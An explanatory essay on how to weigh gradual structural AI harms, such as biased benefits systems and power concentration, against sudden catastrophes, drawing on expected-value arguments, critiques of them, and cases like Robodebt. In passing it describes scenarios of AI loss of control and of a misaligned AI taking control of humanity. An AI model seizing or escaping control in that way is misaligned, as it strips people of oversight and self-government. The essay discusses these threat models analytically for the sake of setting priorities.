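# Weighing slow structural harms against sudden catastrophes when setting priorities for AI risk

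## What is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people slowly or suddenly. Software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment can treat some groups worse than others for years, and the owners of the most capable systems can gain wealth and influence at other people's expense. AI could also contribute to a disaster, such as an engineered epidemic, that kills a great many people within weeks. Governments, companies, charities and individuals who want to reduce these harms have limited money and time, and they disagree about which kind to address first. The debate has more than two sides. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies.

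A diffuse structural harm builds up over time, affects many people, and results from how institutions, markets and technology interact, so nobody can trace it to one event or culprit. Suppose most large employers in a country buy screening software trained on past hiring decisions, and the software ranks applicants from one region slightly lower. Each rejection looks ordinary, and none of the employers intended to discriminate. After ten years, people from that region earn less and hold fewer senior posts.

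A sudden catastrophe is a single, datable event that does very great damage in a short time. The usual AI example is a biological attack in which a group uses an AI model to help make a dangerous pathogen it lacks the expertise to make alone. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces the case in three steps, from a model with the relevant capabilities to the release of a biological agent to mass injury and death.

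Writers define "catastrophic" very differently. Chin requires roughly several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, require a harm that affects about 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people today, and from which recovery remains possible. Neither definition requires speed, so "sudden catastrophe" is a narrower category than "catastrophe". Grey and Segerie count mass unemployment among their catastrophic risks, and Chin lists a gradual loss of control over AI alongside a sudden one.

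An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, but it was not an existential catastrophe because Europe recovered. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives examples of existential catastrophes that humans survive. In one, the world never escapes a stable global totalitarian regime. In another, an AI that is far more capable than people, and whose goals conflict with theirs, takes control and keeps humans alive much as humans conserve giant pandas.

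Scholars disagree about whether an existential catastrophe must be sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024) replies in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that this framing overlooks catastrophes that build up over time.

### Four distinctions

People often talk as if AI harms were of two kinds, one sudden, deliberate and still to come, the other gradual, structural and already here. Kasirzadeh finds this division in research papers and in the press, which contrast "existential" risks with "social" or "ethical" ones. One of her examples is a 2023 television interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had left Google to speak openly about existential risk. Hinton said his worries were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on AI ethics, whose concerns he did not regard as "existentially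 serious".

The contrast between slow structural harms and sudden catastrophes mixes four distinctions. The first is whether the damage happens suddenly or gradually. The second is whether it is concentrated or spread out, which depends on how much each victim loses, since the same total can fall heavily on a few people or lightly on many. The term "power concentration" can mislead here, because it means that control over economic, political or military means passes to a few people, firms or states, and the loss then falls on nearly everybody else. The third is whether the harm comes from an agent, meaning a person or system that did something wrong, or from a structure of incentives and institutions. The fourth is whether the harm is happening now or lies in the future.

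In February 2019, people usually sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last link in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding a "structural perspective", which assumes that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They wrote that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

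Their historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped to start and widen the war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI developers have since begun to use the idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, defines structural risks as harms that would not have been prevented by a change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developer intends) or one system's safety controls.

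Under that definition, a structural cause can lead to a sudden event as well as a slow harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example is nuclear war. Deterrence depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state might fear losing its forces and have a reason to shoot first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI could have made the resulting war more likely even if the war involved no autonomous weapons, malfunction or misuse of AI.

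How far back one looks also affects whether a harm seems to have a culprit. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to the unit. One can blame the engineers or the incentives, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that better engineers alone would not have removed the pressure.

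Seizures of power are another case in which speed and cause can vary separately. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a head of state could stage a coup with military AI systems trained to obey them instead of the law. Such a coup might take a day and would need few human accomplices. The profile also includes a fictional scenario, running from 2029 to 2035, in which an AI company gains seats on a government council and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. After thousands of small nudges, the executives of the leading firms make most important decisions, and by the end they could take over openly but don't need to. Power could also become concentrated over decades with less deliberate planning, as automation makes most people's labour, and then their consent, less necessary. All three routes could leave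 the population in much the same position.

Slow structural harms can also end in a sudden catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller AI harms can weaken society until a shock causes unrecoverable collapse. Whether such a collapse counts as sudden or gradual depends on whether one dates it from the shock or from the first erosion of trust or of institutions.

Whether a harm is sudden or gradual is separate from whether it has already happened. Fatal car crashes are sudden and have already happened, while mass unemployment from automation would be gradual and lies mostly ahead. Timing does affect the evidence available. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, documents more than 1,000 instances in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, according to Grey and Segerie. No such record can exist for an event that has never occurred, so estimates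 of its probability rest on models, analogies and judgement.

### The choices at stake

Public research effort is one of the resources in short supply. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, a state body that studies advanced AI models, the AI Security Institute. In the press release announcing the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would work on "the most serious risks", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, maintained that the institute's work would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’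 as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The government's examples mostly involve a criminal or an enemy, and they include fraud, which goes on every day. This suggests that the agenda depended more on whether a harm came from an agent or a structure than on whether it was sudden or gradual.

California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, passed on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". Because of that last phrase, the definition would not cover a model that contributed to one death in each of a thousand unconnected incidents.

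Chin notes that leading AI companies typically assess their models for three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyber offence, and sudden loss of control. Shah and colleagues explain that one company's technical plan excludes structural risks because they form a much bigger category, each may need its own remedy, and the remedy is often a new norm or institution that a developer cannot create alone. They add that some of their technical work would still help, because regulators could more easily demand good behaviour from AI systems if developers knew how to train systems towards any chosen target. The reasons for excluding structural risks concern who can act rather than how bad the harms are, so a government could accept them all and still put structural risks first.

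Careers are harder to divide than budgets, so choosing between slow and sudden harms is harder for a person picking a career. 80,000 Hours lists power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics among its core problems. It lists gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, among its emerging priorities. The organisation knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, so a few career decisions could noticeably change the size of that field.

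### Three invented projects

In this illustration, a funder can pay for one of three projects that cost the same. All the numbers are invented. The unit of harm is the life-year, which is one year of healthy life for one person.

Project A ends a biased benefits system ten years early. Under that system, each of 1 million people loses about a week of healthy life (0.02 life-years) a year, perhaps through wrongly refused payments, untreated illness and poor food. Project B cuts the chance of an AI disaster killing 10 million people from 1% to 0.9%. Project C cuts the chance of a lasting seizure of power over 1 billion people from 5% to 4.9%.

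| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed to the harm | 1 million | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Loss to each | 0.02 life-years a year | Death | A lasting loss of political power |
| Speed | Gradual | Sudden | A day or many years |
| Cause | Mostly structure | Agent, accident or structure | Agents, perhaps with structural help |
| Time | Now | Future | Future |
| What the money buys | A certain benefit | A small cut in a small chance | A small cut in a somewhat larger chance |

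B and C each make a bad outcome less likely by a tenth of a percentage point, so they differ in what that outcome is. The loss in A is already measured in life-years, and the deaths in B can be converted to life-years by assuming how long the victims would otherwise have lived. C is harder to convert because people under a lasting dictatorship may live long and healthy lives. Putting it on the same scale requires deciding what a year without political freedom is worth and how many years "lasting" means.

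### Six views

One way to set priorities is by expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Its defenders often conclude that the largest disasters deserve priority even when they are improbable. Others start from the claims of people being harmed now, and hold that a funder may not pass over them to make a future disaster slightly less likely. A third approach gives priority to harms that would be impossible or prohibitively hard to undo. MacAskill and Assadi focus on lock-in, in which society enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They argue that the values, institutions and distributions of power that might become fixed this century deserve priority alongside existential risk. Kasirzadeh argues that slow harms can themselves lead to existential catastrophe, in which case work to reduce them is partly work to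 prevent catastrophe. Still others reject the comparison because they think these harms share no common scale of value, or that "risk" has several senses.

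## The expected-value case for putting catastrophes first

The usual argument for putting catastrophes first is a calculation. A funder estimates how much harm each project would prevent on average and pays for the one that would prevent the most. The estimate is how much the project changes the probability of the harm, multiplied by the number of people the harm would affect, how much each would lose, and how long the loss would last. Neither the speed of a harm nor its cause enters the calculation, so a sudden catastrophe comes first only if the estimate for preventing it is larger.

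### The three projects compared

| | Change in probability | People affected | Loss to each | Duration | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A (biased benefits system) | 1 | 1 million | 0.02 life-years a year | 10 years | 200,000 life-years |
| Project B (AI disaster) | 0.001 | 10 million | 40 life-years | Once | 400,000 life-years |
| Project C (seizure of power) | 0.001 | 1 billion | 0.1 life-years a year | As long as the regime lasts | 100,000 life-years for each year of the regime |

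Project A stops a harm that would otherwise certainly continue, so the change in probability is 1. Project B averts 10,000 deaths in expectation. If the victims would have lived another 40 years on average, that comes to 400,000 life-years, twice A's total. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) uses the same 40 years for the average loss if everyone alive died suddenly.

B's lead over A would fall to zero if the money cut the probability of disaster by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.1. Nobody could tell those two effects apart by observation, because the disaster has never happened. The 0.02 life-years in A are also a guess, but a researcher could check them against health and payment records.

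Project C needs the extra assumption that a year under the regime is a tenth worse than a year of freedom. C then matches A if the regime would last two years and B if it would last four. A 30-year regime would put C at 3 million life-years, far ahead of both. For someone who thought a year under the regime was only a hundredth worse, the regime would have to last 20 years for C to match A and 40 for it to match B. On these invented numbers, the plain calculation favours preventing the seizure of power, which might be slow or sudden, over preventing the disaster.

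The three projects cost the same, which hides a further step. A funder wants to know what an extra unit of money or work would achieve, and this can differ a lot from the average effect of what others have already spent. Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to find the ways of helping that do the most good, often split the question into three factors:

- Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem.
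- Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve.
- Neglectedness depends on how little others already spend, since an extra dollar is a larger percentage increase in a small field.

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar. Removing the whole 1% risk that B addresses would be worth 4 million life-years. Suppose B costs $10 million, other funders already spend $100 million on the same risk, and each 1% increase in spending removes 1% of the risk. B then increases spending by 10% and saves 400,000 life-years. If others already spent $10 billion, the same $10 million would increase spending by 0.1% and save 4,000 life-years, a fiftieth of what A achieves, even though the risk would be just as large.

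Extra spending also achieves less when several projects reduce the same risk. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% risk that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% risk that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first risk, and a network that monitors waste water for new germs would halve the second. Whichever measure came first would lower the combined risk by half a percentage point, and the other would then lower it by only a quarter of a point. When they wrote, the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing the risk of global catastrophe from AI, so they expected the first large investments to do much more good than later ones.

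### Counting people who do not yet exist

The calculation so far leaves out people not yet born. Suppose that one in a hundred of the disasters B guards against would cause human extinction, and that humanity would otherwise have 100 trillion (10¹⁴) lives ahead of it, or 10 billion a century for a million years. B then cuts the probability of extinction by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, and so saves 1 billion expected lives. The 10,000 deaths it averts among people now alive are negligible by comparison.

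Bostrom reached this kind of result from an argument for speeding up technology. The cluster of galaxies around our own contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. For a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, preventing extinction matters even more than avoiding this delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to delay settlement by more than decades, so delay would waste only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction would waste all of it. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concluded that for standard utilitarians, reducing that risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

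The argument does not depend on people settling other galaxies. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) supposed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with a billion people on it at any time. That allows 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

From this he drew a rule of thumb called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule applies when someone is acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and Bostrom accepts that people have other moral aims. He distinguishes it from the better-known rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action can rule out extinction, so a person who looked only at the worst case would plan for the end of the world.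 MacAskill and Assadi reject Maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk* because people can also improve the long-term future in ways that do not affect existential risk.

Bostrom's argument depends mainly on three assumptions: two good lives are worth twice as much as one, a life is worth the same whenever it occurs, and creating a good life is as valuable as preserving one. He notes that the conclusion still holds if the first two are weakened somewhat. Many people reject the third. Someone who thinks that nobody is wronged or harmed by never being born can accept every figure above and still give the 10¹⁴ lives no weight.

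The argument also gives less support to prioritising sudden catastrophes than it may appear to. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between the first two. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because losing the last 1% would end human history near its beginning. By that reasoning, a disaster that kills 10 million people and lets civilisation recover matters little, and nearly all of B's value comes from the one case in a hundred that goes further. Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes also includes permanent stagnation and a future that is technologically advanced but irreparably bad. Either could arrive slowly and, on his premises, would matter about as much as extinction.

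The calculation also applies to A. Bostrom remarks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly affect existential risk, for better or worse, by enough to outweigh the direct benefit. The same holds on a smaller scale for a fairer benefits system. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, a change of one in 10 billion in the chance of extinction is worth 10,000 lives, more than A's direct benefit. No one could estimate such a change or say with confidence whether A would raise or lower the risk.

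### Counting only people now alive

Many people hold that a catastrophe is bad because of what it does to those who suffer it, and that the absence of future people is not a further loss. Bostrom considered a utilitarian with this view in 2003. If humanity went extinct, each of the roughly 6 billion people then alive would lose about 40 years of life. Bostrom judged that disaster to be in the same "big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes preventing it "a very important but not completely dominating concern". He added that if people then alive had some chance of living for thousands of years with the help of new technology, this utilitarian would have a reason to want that technology soon, and would have to weigh the risk of haste against the risk of people dying of old age while waiting.

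Shulman and Thornley have since estimated, in dollars, what preventing global catastrophes is worth to people alive today. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the average American's risk of dying in such an event over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They list measures such as vaccine research, monitoring for new germs, arms control and AI safety research, which together would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

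Their calculation follows the method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution rules. They assume that the whole package would cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so the package would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, they discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package passes the cost-benefit test without counting benefits to future generations.

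The other inputs to the calculation are cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit our evidence and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Their own best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points. On their most cautious assumptions, the package would stop paying for itself if the reduction fell below about 0.06 points.

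Passing this test shows that governments should spend more on catastrophes than they do, but not that catastrophes should come first. Cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 points saves 5 million lives worldwide at $80,000 each, or $16,000 each if the cut is 0.5 points. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets against malaria could save a life (cited in David Thorstad's 2023 paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*). The best items in the package may well beat bed nets, since they cost much less than the whole; AI safety and governance, for instance, account for at most $10 billion. But somebody has to make that case item by item, and a funder who counts only living people could reasonably split the money.

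Shulman and Thornley also prefer this version for political reasons. They think the argument from future people "overshoots". If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government ought to accept enormous costs for very small reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, or pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters would not accept that, and they argue that the extra spending would add little safety because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test.

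### How long the future is likely to last

The figure of 10¹⁴ lives assumes that if humanity survives this disaster, it will last another million years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high are not entitled to that assumption. If the risk is 10% in every century, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next century, an 81% chance of surviving the next two, and so on. These chances add up to nine, which is the expected number of further centuries humanity will survive. For a constant risk r per century, the expected number is (1 − r)/r, which is four when the risk is 20% and 999 when it is 0.1%.

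Nine centuries at 10 billion lives each is 90 billion lives, so B's one-in-100,000 cut in the chance of extinction saves 900,000 expected lives instead of 1 billion, a reduction of more than 99.9%. Those 900,000 lives are still 90 times the 10,000 deaths that B averts among people now alive, and B still does much better than A if one counts future lives at all. That lead depends on the guess that one in a hundred such disasters would cause extinction. If it were one in 10,000, B would save only 9,000 expected future lives, and its value would no longer depend mostly on the distant future.

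The correction also means that pessimism about risk can weaken the case for reducing it. On Thorstad's simplest model, halving this century's risk is worth half the value of one century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The larger cut saves more people from this century's danger, but the future that follows is likely to be shorter. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less in a more dangerous world. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable than this one raises all these values, but higher risk still lowers them. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20% and nearly 50,000 when it is 0.2%.

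Thorstad's other paper applies a similar criticism to published estimates. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point sounds tiny because it refers to the total risk over a billion years. To have even that small a chance of lasting so long, humanity would need to bring the risk below two in a million per century. Many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times higher.

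Thorstad also reworks a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk from biological catastrophes. On their most favourable model, this would save a year of life for between $0.125 and $5. Thorstad adds the risk of extinction from other causes, which the biosecurity spending would not reduce. With a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises further, to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so here the correction does reverse the ranking. But with a total risk of 1% a century, the cost stays at $50 or less, and biosecurity is again more cost-effective. The comparison therefore depends on how dangerous later centuries will be.

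Defenders of the original argument reply that the danger is temporary. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, new technology has made humanity powerful enough to destroy itself before it has learned to manage the risk, and once it learns, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk fell to 0.01% a century right after the present one, humanity could expect about 10,000 more centuries. That would restore the figure of 10¹⁴ lives, and therefore B's 1 billion.

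*High risk, low reward* accepts that reducing risk now could be very valuable, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and 0.01% a century afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 160 centuries of human life if the period lasts two centuries, 27 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. If the later risk is 1% instead, the same reduction is worth only 1.6 centuries, even if the period lasts just two. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of death for one weekend with a person who faces it every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

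Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting safety. Greater international unity might make governments care about everyone's survival, but India and China each already hold more than 15% of the world's population, so even a single world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either has now. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Toby Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 a century, compared with one in six for all risks combined, and a hostile AI or an engineered disease could follow people to Mars. Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument among the best. Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they should shift resources into safety. But his model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the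 risks that worry pessimists come from technology, and it assumes that societies will spend on safety as they ought to.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the perils, for example by placing civilisation under a single entity able to control every existential risk. This is a serious gap for anyone deciding between AI risks. But ending the perils that way would also be close to what Project C is meant to prevent, because one entity would have permanent control over everyone.

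### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

A funder who doubts the time of perils hypothesis can still give it some weight. Suppose she gives it a 1% chance of being true and otherwise expects a 10% risk in every century. B then saves about 11 million expected lives, 10 million of which come from the 1% chance that the hypothesis is true. So even a sceptic's calculation may rest mainly on a scenario she thinks very unlikely. In this case, the chance that her money both prevents extinction and secures a long, safe future is one in 10 million.

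Many people find it absurd that such a remote possibility should settle the matter. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why the absurdity is hard to avoid. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by another 0.1% of its current value, and each still looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

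Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unwelcome features. A "reckless" theory favours giving up any certain good for a chance, however small, of a large enough prize. Expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, as when each additional good life adds the same amount of value. A "timid" theory sometimes permits refusing an increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. On the third kind of theory, one prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

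Most critics of the astronomical numbers want timidity, and there are several ways to get it. One is to cap how much value any outcome can have. But suppose 10 billion years of happy life is already close to the cap, and a person faces a fair coin toss that gives them 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. They must then refuse to raise the heads outcome to 10⁸⁰ happy years if doing so adds one second of misery on tails. A cap also makes the value of helping people today depend on how many happy lives there have been in distant galaxies, because those lives may already have used up most of the available value.

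A rule of ignoring very small probabilities could end up ignoring everything, because any outcome has a minute probability if described in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. Even then, near the cut-off, a trillionth of a percent more probability can matter more than saving any number of additional lives.

Recklessness also has strange consequences, since a reckless person would prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible but spend nearly everything looking for it instead of building a utopia. They leave the paradox unresolved. Their result therefore doesn't vindicate the astronomical argument, but critics can't reject it merely by calling it fanatical, because the alternatives have strange consequences too.

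A more practical reply is that the relevant probabilities are not especially small. Shulman and Thornley's 1% per decade is much larger than many risks people insure against. According to a summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Petra Kosonen accepts for the sake of argument that we should discount small probabilities, but still resists the conclusion that we can therefore ignore the far future.

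If a funder ignores small probabilities, the value she assigns to Project B depends on which probability she compares with her cut-off. Suppose she ignores every chance below one in 50,000. Without B, the chance of extinction from the disaster is one in 10,000, which is above her cut-off. The difference B makes to that chance is one in 100,000, which is below it. The 1 billion expected future lives still count if she applies the cut-off to the chance of extinction. If she applies it to the difference B makes, those lives are excluded and B is again worth 400,000 life-years.

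A rule for ignoring tiny probabilities is awkward to apply to the difference an action makes, because most worthwhile precautions make only a small difference in any one case. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, points out that it is hard to find a principle that rules out mainstream work on the long-term future without also ruling out voting, fastening a seatbelt or building safer nuclear reactors. He does not think this justifies every gamble, and calls it naive to put preventing extinction above everything else when the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

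## The case for putting present and structural harms first

When setting priorities, many people who study AI's effects on job applicants, tenants, patients and welfare claimants start with the people it is hurting now, rather than with the expected value of making a possible disaster less likely. They hold that the people being hurt have a claim to help, and that a funder may not set that claim aside by multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous number of lives.

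Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, became known for showing that face-detection software missed her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked her about existential risk, she said the "x-risk" she worried about was "being excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She mentioned autonomous weapons, as well as systems that "kill people slowly" by cutting them off from health care, housing and work. On the podcast Your Undivided Attention, she named algorithmic bias, discrimination and the concentration of power in technology companies as the most urgent risks.

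In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. They also compared chatbots to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that cannot reason. That comparison doesn't fit current models, but the harms they listed don't depend on it, since a system can discriminate whether or not it reasons.

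People who hold this view disagree about how seriously to take the risk of catastrophe. Timnit Gebru, who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, considers claims of existential risk overblown, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). In *AI and the falling sky*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) take the risk seriously but object that focusing on it draws attention away from five harms already under way: biased algorithms, false output, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and loss of privacy. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that investigates automated decisions, also accepts that long-term risks matter. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), calls for a "rights-first" approach to both present and future harms.

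### Structural injustice

Much of this writing draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Her *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) describes Sandy, a sales clerk with two children. A developer has bought Sandy's building to convert into condominiums. The flats near her job cost too much, and the waiting list for a housing subsidy is two years long. She spends her savings on a car so she can live further out, and after two months she finds a small flat 45 minutes' drive from work. The landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she no longer has, so she may become homeless.

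Nobody in the story broke a rule, and one letting agent went out of his way to help. Yet Young denies that Sandy simply had bad luck. A city with this housing market and these planning rules will predictably leave some people in her position. Young (2005) later defined structural injustice in *Responsibility and Global Justice*. It exists when the combined actions of many people and institutions put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while the same arrangements give other people power or abundance.

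Such arrangements last because people adapt to them. Families who can afford it move to the suburbs for better schools. Suburban schools then improve further and the neighbourhoods those families left become poorer, which makes it sensible for the next families to move too.

Young concluded that the usual way of assigning responsibility, which looks for the person whose act caused the harm, often fails here. She proposed that everyone who contributes to an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it, and that how much each should do depends partly on their power and how much they benefit. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) applies the idea to decision-making software. It argues that a chain of decisions can produce injustice even if nobody is to blame at any single point. One remedy is to change what follows from a prediction. For instance, a bank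 might offer a smaller loan to an applicant with a low score instead of refusing one.

### How discrimination entrenches itself

Software can keep an old bias going. Suppose a benefits office can check 1,000 claims a year. Groups X and Y both make mistakes on 5% of their claims, but inspectors have always distrusted X, so last year they checked 600 claims from X and 400 from Y. They found 30 mistakes in X's claims and 20 in Y's.

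The office trains a system on these files. Since 60% of the known mistakes come from X, the system assigns 60% of next year's checks to X. Inspectors again find 30 mistakes in X and 20 in Y, which seems to confirm the forecast. The gap never closes, although the two groups behave identically. If the office instead sends every check to the group with more recorded mistakes, the gap grows. The files show 80 mistakes in X and 20 in Y after one year, and 130 and 20 after two years.

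Over time the office comes to rely on the system, employing fewer inspectors and planning its budget around the scores. Human reviewers may not correct the bias. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington reported an experiment in 2025 in which 528 people chose job candidates, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI model. Without advice, they picked white and non-white candidates about equally often, but when the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time.

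A careful analyst could remove the bias in this example by dividing mistakes by checks, which gives 5% for both groups. The problem is harder to fix when the decisions change the people being judged. Suppose wrongly stopped payments push families in X into debt and force them to move house often, so that they actually start making mistakes on 7% of their claims. The files would then be accurate, and a statistically sound system would still single out X.

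*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) examines a similar problem in policing. It compares software that forecasts crime from past patterns with a camera system that detects a crime under way and recommends sending a patrol. Both may make more errors that hurt minorities. But the past patterns help predict crime only because injustice shaped the world they describe, whereas the camera detects a current event regardless of its deeper causes. By this test, a forecast can be accurate and still unfair. In *Algorithmic Injustices*, Birhane and Cummins (2019) likewise argue that technical fixes are not enough and that work on the problem should centre on the groups it hurts most.

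### Cases on record

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused roughly 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, by an early estimate. Officials often demanded back a whole year's benefit because of a small error, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model gave people without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model contributed to the harm by helping to decide whom officials examined, but the repayment demands came from officials and a harsh reading of the law, and some of those demands predated the model.

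Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, involved no AI in the modern sense, but it is evidence of how much damage a simple automated rule can do. The scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and to have hidden income while claiming. The government unlawfully raised debts of about 1.76 billion dollars against some 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel".

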